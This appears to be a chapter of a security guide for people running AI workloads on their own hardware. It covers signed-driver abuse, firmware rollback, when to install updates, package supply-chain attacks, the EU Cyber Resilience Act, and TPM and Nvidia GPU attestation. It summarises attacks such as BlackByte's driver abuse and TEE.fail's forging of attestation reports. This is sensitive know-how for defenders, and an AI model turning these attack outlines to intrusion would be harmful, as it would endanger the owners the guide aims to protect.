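An attacker who already has administrator rights on Windows can install an old driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to control the kernel. In 2022, the ransomware group BlackByte did this with a driver from MSI Afterburner, a popular program for adjusting graphics cards. The signed driver let other programs read and write protected memory, and the attackers used it to disable security software. They brought the driver with them, so MSI Afterburner didn't have to be installed already.

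Updating a driver doesn't stop attackers from using its older versions. Microsoft maintains a blocklist of vulnerable drivers, which Windows 11 has used by default since 2022. The owner should leave it on, but it blocks only drivers that Microsoft has added.

### Rollback protection and its cost

Some devices prevent a return to old firmware by recording the minimum security version in fuses, tiny connections in the chip that the device can break but never restore. Suppose a graphics card has two broken fuses and runs firmware 1.0, which has security version 2. Release 1.1 fixes a display fault and keeps security version 2, so the owner can still go back to 1.0. Release 1.2 fixes a serious flaw and has security version 3. The first time the card starts with 1.2, it breaks a third fuse and from then on rejects 1.0 and 1.1.

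Some firmware updates prevent downgrading. If release 1.2 is one of them and crashes during long AI jobs, the owner can't reinstall 1.1 and has to wait for 1.3. Before installing firmware, the owner should therefore check the release notes for a warning that downgrading will be impossible.

At least one Supermicro controller had no such protection. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) reports that the controller's latest firmware at the time still accepted version 01.03.47, which had the original signature flaw.

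The January 2026 fix blocks older images on the boards Ivanov examined, but only because those images have parts in positions that the new rules don't allow. If a future release in the new layout has a flaw, the rules will still allow that release to be installed after the next fix. Supermicro also kept the same signing key, which Ivanov recommends replacing. Owners can't return to the older firmware after installing the fix, and some boards need an intermediate release before they can install it.

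### Judging a firmware vendor

NIST SP 800-193, published by the US standards institute in 2018, divides firmware security into protection, detection and recovery. Protection prevents unauthorised changes, detection finds any that occur, and recovery restores good firmware. Supermicro's controllers have a mixed record on these three functions.

| Function | Question for the vendor | Evidence on Supermicro |
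|---|---|---|
| Protection | What checks an update, and does the check cover everything that will run? | Researchers bypassed the original check and the first two fixes |
| Detection | Which parts does the device check at every start? | On the X13SEM-F board in 2025, only the program that starts the controller's operating system |
| Recovery | Where is the backup copy, and can the running firmware overwrite it? | The buyer has to ask about the particular board |

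Detection was weak because the controller didn't check its kernel at start-up, so Ivanov's altered kernel ran normally. For an office with one AI server, recovery probably deserves the most attention, since failed updates are more common than firmware attacks. A backup in separate, protected memory is much more useful than a backup that the damaged firmware has to restore. Vendors should also be able to say how long they took to fix their last few serious flaws.

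### GPU driver flaws in 2026

GPU vendors publish security bulletins several times a year. In January, Nvidia fixed several high-severity flaws, including CVE-2025-33218 (listed by GCVE at 7.8) in the kernel part of its Windows driver. A February bulletin from AMD (2026) covers a graphics driver flaw rated 8.8 and debugging code that AMD had left active in its video decoder firmware.

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14 flaws in Nvidia's May bulletin, most of them rated high. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, has a score of 8.8. The UAE Cyber Security Council places it in the Linux driver, which could use memory after releasing it. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 flaws and rates them all low.

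The ratings are probably low because an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. On an AI server, the vendor's higher scores are a better guide, because a malicious model file that takes over the runtime gives the attacker that ability, and the runtime needs access to the GPU driver. A driver flaw could then take the attacker from the runtime's limited account to full control of the machine.

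### Checking one Linux machine

The workstation in the earlier inventory runs Ubuntu with Nvidia driver 580.95. Its owner can use the program fwupd to download and install system firmware updates from the Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS), where hardware makers upload them.

1. Check the source of each package. The first two commands below show the firmware that LVFS offers, and the third shows which server would supply the driver. It should be one of Ubuntu's own. If the board maker doesn't use LVFS, get the firmware from its support page for the exact model.

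```
fwupdmgr refresh
fwupdmgr get-updates
apt-cache policy nvidia-driver-580
```

2. Let the tools check the signatures, and don't override a warning. The package manager verifies Canonical's signature and fwupd verifies the one from LVFS. The board may then check the maker's signature itself. `mokutil --sb-state` shows whether Secure Boot is on. `modinfo -F signer nvidia` names the signer of the installed driver, but only the kernel verifies that signature.
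3. Compare version numbers part by part. Driver 580.95 is older than 580.159, because 95 is less than 159. For AMD processors, compare the output of `grep microcode /proc/cpuinfo` with AMD's table of fixed versions.
4. Read the vendor's own security bulletin. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists 580.159.03 and lower as affected in this series, so 580.95 needs an update. Secondary notices sometimes confuse the last affected version with the first fixed one, so take the exact limit from Nvidia. For AMD's microcode flaw, Ubuntu suggests looking for "AMD-SB-7033" or "EntrySign" in the firmware description.
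5. Make an image of the system disk while the old driver works. Save the current firmware file from the maker's site and write down the firmware settings. Find out whether the board has a second firmware chip or can recover from a USB stick. Keep the disk's recovery key on another device, because a firmware update can stop automatic unlocking.

### Checking one Windows machine

1. Download the driver from the GPU maker's site and the firmware from the PC or board maker's page for the exact model. Don't use a link from an email or a separate "driver updater" program.
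2. Run the command below on the driver installer, using its real file name. The status should be `Valid` and the signer should be the GPU maker. Then unpack the installer without running it and check the driver's `.cat` file in the same way. Microsoft should be the signer there. Board firmware often has no signature that Windows can check, so compare its hash with the maker's if there is one.

```
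Get-AuthenticodeSignature .\driver.exe |
  Format-List Status, SignerCertificate
```

3. Run `nvidia-smi` to see the installed version. For the May flaws, TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* gives 596.36 as the minimum for current GeForce cards and 582.53 for the older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations.
4. Compare those versions with Nvidia's bulletin, and look for bulletins on the board and processor too. Version 596.36 dates from 28 April, but Cybersecurity Help published its entry on the flaws only on 19 May. A driver may therefore contain security fixes that the vendor hasn't yet announced.
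5. Create a folder on another drive and copy the installed drivers to it, for example with `pnputil /export-driver * D:\drivers`. Save the old driver installer and firmware file as well. Before updating the firmware, save the BitLocker recovery key somewhere else, suspend BitLocker, and check that the board accepts the old firmware if the new version fails.

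## Deciding when to install an update

A release that passes every check can still be malicious or broken. If the owner waits a few days before installing it, someone else may find the problem first. But waiting also leaves any flaw that the release fixes unpatched. *YUL* (2026), a paper on coding agents, objects that waiting periods, which many tools call cooldowns, lengthen the time that projects spend on outdated packages with known flaws. The best delay therefore depends on how long bad releases last, how soon attackers use a published fix, and who can reach the machine.

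### How long bad releases stay available

Malicious versions of popular packages usually disappear within hours. The times in the table come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*, Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026), and Help Net Security's report on the October attack.

| Malicious release | Time available |
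|---|---|
| chalk, debug and other npm packages, September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| s1ngularity attack on npm packages, 2025 | About 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx (a Python package), March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Axios (an npm package), March 2026 | About 3 hours until discovery |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
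| LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images | 2 hours 34 minutes |

LiteLLM puts the March exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's longer figure is more convincing. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so it can't have quarantined the package before then. The download count also suggests a longer exposure. PyPI estimates about 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute in normal use, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, but the malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads.

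A malicious release can stay available after someone detects it. In October, security companies noticed the malware in LiteLLM v1.107.0 within six minutes, but LiteLLM's staff learned of it only about 80 minutes after publication. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the container images took longest to remove because it was early morning in California and the team had to wake the people with registry access. Help Net Security reports that until the images were removed, anyone who requested the image by the tag `latest` or `main-stable` got the malicious build.

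Broken releases can last longer, as two cases described by LiteLLM show. Versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke one kind of caching for some customers, whose daily spending doubled or tripled between 4 and 10 July 2026. Every request still succeeded, so only the cache statistics and the bill showed the fault. In September, version 1.100.0 was the stable release for about four days before a fix came out for runaway memory use, which had pushed one customer's process to 61 GB. A three-day wait might have missed either fault, but a week would probably have been enough.

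### Fixes that arrive before the warning

Some owners install a new version only when a scanner reports a flaw in the old one. This would have delayed the fix for CVE-2026-7482, which let outsiders read Ollama's memory. Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, but the flaw had no CVE number until 28 April, so a scanner that relies on CVE feeds could not have reported it for those 62 days. An owner who installed each release a week after it came out would have had the fix by 4 March.

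Vendors sometimes publish the fix first deliberately. LiteLLM fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in a stable release and published the advisory afterwards, which gave users a chance to update before attackers heard about it. Other projects never publish an advisory. SC Media's *BSides SF* (2025) reports that Aikido Security, which uses an AI model to search open-source change notes for unannounced fixes, found more than 500 undisclosed flaws in 2024. Of these, 67% were still unreported months after the fix. Aikido sells security software and nobody outside the company has confirmed its figures, but the Ollama case shows that the problem is real.

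An owner also cannot simply sort releases into security updates and ordinary ones. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *August Townhall Updates*, count 79 security fixes in LiteLLM in a single month. At that rate nearly every release is a security update, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone could reach the flaw on this particular machine.

### Comparing the two risks

A rough calculation helps here. Suppose a break-in would cost the owner €100,000, whether it came through an old flaw or a malicious release. The expected loss from waiting *d* days is

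*q* × *r* × *d* × €100,000

where *q* is the chance that the release fixes a serious flaw on this machine, and *r* is the chance per day that someone exploits that flaw here. The expected loss from a malicious release is

*p* × *u*(*d*) × €100,000

where *p* is the chance that the release is malicious, and *u*(*d*) is the share of malicious releases that are still available and undetected after *d* days.

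The best available figure for *u* comes from William Woodruff's November 2025 case for waiting periods. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week, so *u*(7) is about 0.20. The other values of *u* are guesses that fit the exposure times: 1 for immediate installation, 0.35 after one day, 0.25 after three and 0.10 after thirty. For *p*, we assume that 1 release in 1,000 is malicious.

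The isolated workstation accepts requests only from itself, so an attacker needs an indirect route, such as a malicious model file, and *r* is 0.01% per day. The exposed server is a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach, and its *r* is 1% per day. For an ordinary release, *q* is 5%, the chance that it fixes a serious flaw. If the vendor has announced such a flaw and the machine has it, *q* is 100%. The table shows the sum of the two losses.

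| Wait | Workstation, ordinary release | Workstation, announced flaw | Server, ordinary release | Server, announced flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| 1 day | €35.50 | €45 | €85 | €1,035 |
| 3 days | €26.50 | €55 | €175 | €3,025 |
| 7 days | €23.50 | €90 | €370 | €7,020 |
| 30 days | €25 | €310 | €1,510 | €30,010 |

For ordinary releases, the workstation does best by waiting a week, though any wait from three days to a month is nearly as good. The server should wait at most a day, and should install a fix for an announced flaw immediately. For an ordinary release, waiting one day is better than installing at once if *r* is below 1.3% per day, while waiting seven days is better than installing at once only if *r* is below about 0.23% per day.

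These results depend on guesses. Attackers seem to favour LiteLLM, and if 1 in 100 of its ordinary releases were malicious, the server would do best to wait one to three days. The daily chance of an attack also varies, jumping when someone publishes a working exploit. Woodruff chose prominent attacks that somebody had caught, so the true *u*(7) may be higher than 0.20. The calculation also leaves out broken releases, and including them would favour waiting a week over waiting three days.

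Attacks on announced flaws can take a while to appear. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-42271, which let any logged-in user run commands on the gateway. CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were using it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), and gave US federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. An owner who had waited a week in April would probably have been safe, but the attacks may have started well before CISA confirmed them. A flaw that looks unreachable when announced can also become urgent later. In this case, researchers had found that a second flaw, in a web library LiteLLM uses, removed the need to log in.

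### Attacks that outlast the wait

Waiting a week to install updates would not have stopped two of the best-known supply-chain attacks of recent years. Someone spent about two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, then released a version with a hidden backdoor in February 2024. A Microsoft engineer found it about five weeks later because logins on his test machine had become slightly slow. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the company's build process, and from March 2020 the company sent customers signed updates that contained a backdoor, which nobody exposed until December.

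Avoiding the malicious SolarWinds update would have required waiting about 260 days. Even for the workstation, that delay costs €130 in the calculation above, more than the entire €100 risk of getting a malicious release by installing immediately. XZ Utils provides a better argument for waiting. Many Linux servers never received the backdoor because their distributions were still using older versions. A distribution can be slow to adopt new versions if it adds security fixes to its old ones separately.

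Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to adapt by keeping their malware inactive until the waiting period has passed. GitHub says a delay does little to stop dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. But a delay can still help against a compromised build system, depending on the malware. LiteLLM's October release came from a compromised pipeline, and users who waited one day would have avoided it because the malware was easy to spot.

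### Faster attacks, and fixes that go to some users first

Fixing a flaw in open-source software means changing the source, so anyone can compare the two versions to find what was wrong. LiteLLM claims that AI agents now do this before users have had time to upgrade, but it gives no measurements. Aikido's project offers some support for the claim, because it was already using AI models to search for unannounced fixes in 2024, and an attacker could do the same.

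If AI made attacks on the workstation ten times as likely, the best wait before installing ordinary releases on it would fall from seven days to between one and three. Waiting one day or three would cost €40, compared with €55 for seven. There would be no reason to delay updates on the exposed server.

LiteLLM plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws to its private registry first, which helps the organisations that use it. Everyone else stays vulnerable for longer without knowing it, and an attacker who obtains the private version can compare it with the public one to find the flaw. When such a fix becomes public, other users should install it the same day, because LiteLLM will have judged the flaw to be among the most severe.

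### If everybody waits

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install bad releases and be harmed by them. By that reasoning, waiting stops working once everyone does it. Woodruff replied that people who wait rely mostly on security companies, which are paid to find malware and can do so without anyone being harmed first (recounted in Brockmeier 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

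The two LiteLLM attacks only partly support this reply. In October, companies that inspect new packages raised the alarm within minutes. Woodruff, commenting in a discussion carlana started about Paterson's post, also counts the March release as a success for scanners, but that is doubtful. FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, says it was the first to report that release to PyPI, and the malware was discovered because it crashed a user's computer.

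Still, waiting can be worthwhile even if scanners catch few malicious releases. In the calculation above, waiting a week to update the workstation beats installing at once if at least 4% of malicious releases are found and removed within that week. The objection matters more for the community as a whole, and more people are now waiting. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, and found that 135 had adopted a delay by the end of April 2026. In July, GitHub made a three-day delay the default for everyone, except for security updates.

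Paterson would rather have an upload queue, where the package site itself holds each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. The project's real developers would also get a notice and could stop a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees that this would be better but thinks instant publication is now hard to take away. A queue would also need a faster route for urgent fixes, and an attacker with a maintainer's account could try to use that route.

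### A procedure for installing updates

1. **Fix the exact version and its hash.** For Python packages, `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes` writes a lock file, a list of every package with its version and hash. `pip freeze` records only versions. The hash also protects against someone adding a malicious file to an old release, which PyPI plans to prevent once a release is 14 days old, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Adds 3-Day Dependabot Cooldown to Limit Poisoned Package Adoption* (2026). Request container images by hash, never by a tag such as `latest`.

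2. **Set the delay.** The first setting below goes in `~/.config/uv/uv.toml` and the second in `~/.config/pip/pip.conf`. `P7D` means seven days. PyPI expected pip to accept this form from version 26.1.

```
exclude-newer = "P7D"
```

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
```

3. **Test the delay** by requesting a package version published yesterday, which the installer should refuse. One project in Tanaka and colleagues' data had misspelled the setting, so its delay did nothing. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, mentions an old version of pnpm, a JavaScript installer, that ignored the setting altogether. An office can enforce the rule for everyone with a proxy between its machines and the package sites. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, says his refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones he checked were all harmless.

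4. **Cover what the package manager doesn't.** These settings have no effect on Ollama's desktop updater, LM Studio's runtime packs or a graphics driver. Turn off automatic installation for these where possible, and set a weekly date to install the newest release that is at least a week old. Wait longer for firmware that can't be downgraded, unless it fixes a serious flaw.

5. **Write down the exception for urgent fixes.** Name the person who decides and the sources they read every working day: the vendor's release notes and security page, and CISA's list of exploited flaws. The exception should shorten the wait but never skip the signature and source checks, because an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix. The command below lifts pip's delay for one version of the invented runtime Heron.

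```
python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D heron==4.2.1
```

6. **Prefer the smallest fix.** LiteLLM adds security fixes to its last four minor release lines, so an owner can often take the fix without the new features. If no safe release is ready, block the vulnerable function. For CVE-2026-42271, that meant blocking two web addresses on the gateway.

7. **Install in stages.** Start with a test machine that holds no client data or real access keys, then update one working machine, then the rest. Leave at least a day between stages for ordinary releases and an hour or so for urgent ones. The test machine won't find everything. The memory fault in LiteLLM 1.100.0 appeared only when the AI provider kept failing and a database was unreachable at the same time, so the first working machine needs watching under real load.

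8. **Test the way back.** Keep the previous installer, its hash, the settings and a copy of any database, because a new version may change the database so that the old one can't read it. Restore all of this once on the test machine. Going back to the old version is enough for a broken release. After a malicious one, the owner also has to rebuild the machine and replace every password and key it held.

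A machine without a network needs one more step, because someone has to carry the files to it. Download and check each release on a connected machine, let it wait there, and then sign a list of the approved files with the office's own key. This key should be on a hardware token or a third computer, so that an intruder on the connected machine can't sign anything. The commands for one file are:

```
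sha256sum heron-4.2-linux.tar.gz > transfer-058.txt
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f transfer_key -n updates transfer-058.txt
```

On the offline machine, which already has the matching public key in `allowed_signers`, the owner checks the signature and then the hash:

```
ssh-keygen -Y verify -f allowed_signers -I owner@office \
  -n updates -s transfer-058.txt.sig < transfer-058.txt
sha256sum -c transfer-058.txt
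```

The number 058 goes up with each transfer. The owner should refuse any number lower than the last, to prevent someone from swapping in an old drive. A monthly transfer is usually enough, because few attackers can reach the machine and malware on it can't send anything out directly.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Owners can plan better if vendors promptly say which releases fix a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to do this. Under the text adopted in 2024, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of the others from 11 December 2027.

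A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, including a break-in that could put malicious code into the product, but the final report for these is due a month after the fuller notice. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, so they don't appear in public scanners. However, the manufacturer must also inform affected users. These rules also cover products already on the market.

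From December 2027, manufacturers must fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must separate security updates from feature updates, which would let an owner install security updates quickly and wait a week or more before installing feature updates. Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default, but users must be able to turn them off or postpone them.

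Once a fix is out, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. A release note such as Ollama's "harden update flows" would hardly meet this requirement. In justified cases, the act lets a manufacturer delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. LiteLLM's private registry might fit that exception for customers who can use it, but making other users of the same product wait is harder to reconcile with the duty to supply fixes without delay.

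The act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A company that sells a version of the software or charges for related services is probably a manufacturer, which may well include the companies behind Ollama and LiteLLM. An organisation that supports open-source software meant for commercial use, but doesn't sell it, can be an "open-source software steward". Stewards need a written security policy and have some reporting duties, but they can't be fined. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties under the act. If a runtime comes from a purely volunteer project, no vendor is legally obliged to warn its users, so they have to follow the project's release notes and security page themselves.

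## Measuring what the machine runs after an update

Installing a release doesn't guarantee that the machine is running it. When an owner updates Nvidia's driver on Linux, for example, the old kernel driver usually stays in memory until the next restart, although the new files are already on disk. An intruder with administrator rights could also leave the genuine files in place and load something else. Hashing the files on disk would reveal neither problem. The owner needs a record of what started, kept where the software can't rewrite it.

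### How a PC records its own start

Most recent PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a protected chip or part of the processor with its own memory and keys. In measured boot, each start-up stage hashes the next stage and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM before running that stage. Measured boot only records what runs and, unlike Secure Boot, doesn't block anything.

The TPM keeps its record in registers. Software can't write a value of its choice to them. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the current value:

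new value = hash(old value, measurement)

We can reuse the toy hash from the transparency log, which is the remainder when 3 × left + 5 × right is divided by 97. The register starts at 0, the firmware's measurement is 20 and the boot program's is 31.

- After the firmware: 3 × 0 + 5 × 20 = 100, remainder 3
- After the boot program: 3 × 3 + 5 × 31 = 164, remainder 67

Suppose an attacker replaces the boot program with one whose measurement is 32. The firmware submits the 32 before the program runs, so the register ends at 72. The malicious program can't set the register back to 67 directly, but it can submit more measurements. In this toy version, an invented measurement of 9 would give 3 × 72 + 5 × 9 = 261, which leaves a remainder of 67 again. Nobody knows how to find such a measurement for SHA-256.

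Nothing measures the first boot stage, so an attacker who replaces it can report the genuine firmware's measurement. Measured boot therefore works only if the board protects that stage, for instance with a key hash stored in the chip.

The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A verifier, the program that judges the record, can repeat the calculation from the log to find out which component changed. On an Ubuntu PC, these registers are the most useful after an update:

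| Register | What goes into it | When it should change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | System firmware | After a firmware update |
| 2 | Start-up code from add-in cards, such as a graphics card | After a change of card or card firmware |
| 4 | Boot programs, often including the kernel | After an update to one of them |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings and keys | After a change of keys |
| 9 | Files that the boot menu program loads | After a kernel update, and often after a driver update |

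On Windows, BitLocker can have the TPM release the disk's key only when certain registers hold their expected values. A firmware update may change those values, so the owner should suspend BitLocker before updating.

Board makers rarely publish the register values to expect, though LVFS lists the value of register 0 for some firmware. If no value is published, the owner can compare register 0 with that of another machine of the same model after the same update, or at least check that only the expected registers changed.

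### Asking for a signed report

An infected operating system can display false register values, so it is better to have a second computer request a signed report. With its request, it sends a random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce together, using a key that never leaves the chip. Without the nonce, an attacker could save a report from before the infection and keep presenting it.

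The commands below assume that the owner created a signing key in the TPM when setting up the machine and copied the public key to the second computer as `ak.pem`. The first and last commands run on the second computer, and the middle one runs on the machine under test. The owner copies the nonce and the report files between the two computers.

```
openssl rand -hex 20 > nonce.txt

tpm2_quote -c ak.ctx -l sha256:0,2,4,7,9 -q $(cat nonce.txt) \
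  -m quote.msg -s quote.sig -o quote.pcrs

tpm2_checkquote -u ak.pem -m quote.msg -s quote.sig \
  -f quote.pcrs -g sha256 -q $(cat nonce.txt)
```

### Nvidia's GPU attestation, step by step

Some Nvidia GPUs can produce a similar report about their own firmware. The Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* outlines the process, and Gu and colleagues give most of the detail for the H100.

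1. **Challenge.** The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the card through the driver.
2. **Signed report.** The card returns 64 records, which contain hashes of its firmware and settings. The report also includes the nonce and identifies the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
3. **Certificates.** Five certificates link the card's signing key to Nvidia. Two come from the card and three from the kernel driver. The verifier replaces the last one, Nvidia's root certificate, with its own stored copy, because a malicious driver could otherwise supply a false chain. It then checks the report's signature.
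4. **Revocation.** The verifier asks Nvidia's certificate status service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, this request has a nonce too, so that nobody can replay an old "good" answer.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier uses the version numbers from the report to fetch the matching reference values from Nvidia. These come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), whose signatures and certificates also need checking. The verifier then compares each measurement with the allowed values.
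6. **Result.** If everything passes, the user can switch the card to its ready state. NVIDIA warns that if anyone resets this state later, the driver won't load until the whole virtual machine restarts.

Gu and colleagues place the certificate and revocation checks before the report, which doesn't affect the outcome.

### What the "driver" measurement leaves out

Despite its name, the comparison in step 5 does not appear to cover Nvidia's kernel driver. The forum user who described the process compiled and loaded a modified version of that driver, and the driver check still passed. A reply explained that the card measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the kernel driver. The thread isn't official documentation, but the explanation fits the user's test, and a card has no obvious way to inspect software on the main processor.

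This gap is serious because a malicious kernel driver can read the prompts before they reach the GPU. In confidential computing, the main processor has to close the gap by measuring the protected virtual machine in which the driver runs. Intel (2026) therefore recommends checking the processor and the GPU together, and warns that checking the GPU alone isn't a complete solution. Intel's service accepts reports from up to eight GPUs at once.

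Even the combined check may measure only the virtual machine's startup. To cover a driver that loads later, the forum user suggested two Linux features, IMA and dm-verity. With IMA, the kernel hashes files before using them and adds the hashes to TPM register 10. The boot option `ima_policy=tcb` covers programs, drivers and the firmware files that drivers load, and it works on an ordinary workstation with a TPM. This option normally doesn't cover a model file that Ollama reads from its own limited account, so the owner still has to hash that file separately.

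### Remote, local or on the premises

Nvidia offers three ways to check a report.

| Option | Who compares the measurements | What it still needs from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Remote service | Nvidia, which returns a signed result | A working service for every check |
| Local verifier | A program on the owner's machine | Reference values and certificate status, over the network |
| Trust Outpost | Software on the owner's premises | An agreement, plus reference values and certificate status, which it stores |

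The remote service is the easiest to set up, but the owner has to accept Nvidia's verdict, and the service can be unavailable. Intel's service normally forwards GPU reports to Nvidia's and returns no result if Nvidia's fails. Nvidia doesn't guarantee availability to customers without an access key and may slow down their requests.

The local verifier makes the comparison itself, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the verifier still contacts NVIDIA for the reference values and certificate status. A program on an infected machine can also report a false pass, so the verifier should run on a second computer or in a protected virtual machine.

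NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends Trust Outpost for machines without an internet connection. Trust Outpost uses stored certificate data, so an isolated machine will keep accepting a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked until someone brings in newer data.

With all three options, Nvidia issues the card's identity and decides which measurements are correct, so firmware it made for only one customer could pass.

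### Which hardware can produce a report

NVIDIA lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition for its confidential container system. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* also names Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA requires driver release 575 or later for Blackwell cards in general, and 580 or later for the RTX Pro 6000. The main processor needs Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which create protected virtual machines and come with server processors, not ordinary desktop ones.

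The RTX Pro 6000 is probably the most realistic choice for an office. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a self-hosted server with eight of these cards, and each virtual machine gets a whole card because this setup doesn't support splitting cards.

Owners of other hardware can measure less.

| Machine | What the owner can measure | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
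| PC with a consumer graphics card | The PC's start, through the TPM; hashes of the driver and GPU firmware files | The firmware running on the card |
| Mac with an Apple chip | Whether Apple's start-up protections are on; on managed Macs, a signed report of the macOS version and some security settings | GPU and neural-processor firmware separately from macOS |
| PC with a neural processor | The PC's start, through the TPM; hashes of the processor's driver and firmware files | The firmware running on the neural processor |

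*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) confirms that Nvidia's process doesn't help someone renting a consumer Blackwell card. The paper proposes recognising a particular card from small differences in its memory timing, without special hardware or a vendor's key. This could reveal a swapped card, but not malicious firmware.

On a Mac, `csrutil authenticated-root status` shows whether macOS checks its system files against Apple's signed seal. Makers of neural processors for PCs don't appear to offer owners a signed report of the firmware the chip is running. Owners can confirm that the firmware file on disk came from a genuine package, but they have to rely on the chip to check and run it.

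### Genuine cards that failed

A card can fail the check even if no one has tampered with it. When some Hopper GPUs develop a fault in one of their memory channels, technicians can permanently switch off that channel by changing fuses in the chip, and the card then works normally. According to NVIDIA, this repair also changes the card's measurements. Drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values, so a repaired card can fail. The affected versions are 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113.

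False alarms like these make real ones easy to dismiss. Suppose that, of 10,000 cards with an affected driver, 100 have repaired memory and 1 has altered firmware. All 101 fail the check, so about 99% of the failures are harmless. A better response than dismissing a failure is to keep confidential data off the card, install a fixed driver and repeat the check. If the card still fails, memory repair is no longer a good explanation.

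The detailed results also help distinguish a mismatch from a connection problem. In Nvidia's current format, `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-fetched` is false if the verifier couldn't get the driver's reference values, and `measres` shows whether the measurements matched.

### Reports that attackers forged or borrowed

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, that makes a false report pass verification. The researchers built a device that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and records the traffic. It cost under $1,000 to build with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, while an earlier team had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack requires physical access to the server and a modified operating-system kernel.

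The processor encrypts this memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. When Intel's software signs something, it uses successive pieces of the secret key to look up values in a table. Suppose the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, whose encrypted forms are K, Q, B and M. An attacker who sees the program fetch M, Q and B learns that the key starts with 3, 1, 2 without decrypting anything. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key this way from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection.

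The stolen key was Intel's, so to pass the GPU check as well, the team presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing both checks. The attack worked against applications built with a toolkit called dstack.

WireTap, another attack from the same weeks, targeted Intel's older SGX protection on servers with DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, it also cost under $1,000, and it took the researchers under 45 minutes to get a key for forging reports.

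A quick fix is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks.

Keeping the server in a locked room does not rule out these attacks, because attackers don't need physical access to the office's own server. They can extract a key from a machine they bought, then break into the office's server over the network and use the key to forge its processor reports. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors in known safe locations. This is difficult for a large network of strangers' machines, but an office with one server can easily record the processor's identity on the first day and reject reports from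 any other.

The same precaution helps against a relay attack, in which a compromised machine passes the verifier's challenge to an honest one and returns the honest machine's answer. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the answer is fresh. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats relaying as the main threat when a verifier wants to know where a protected virtual machine is running. For a single server, the owner should save the identities of the TPM, processor and GPU, and check all three each time.

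### Unchecked firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs

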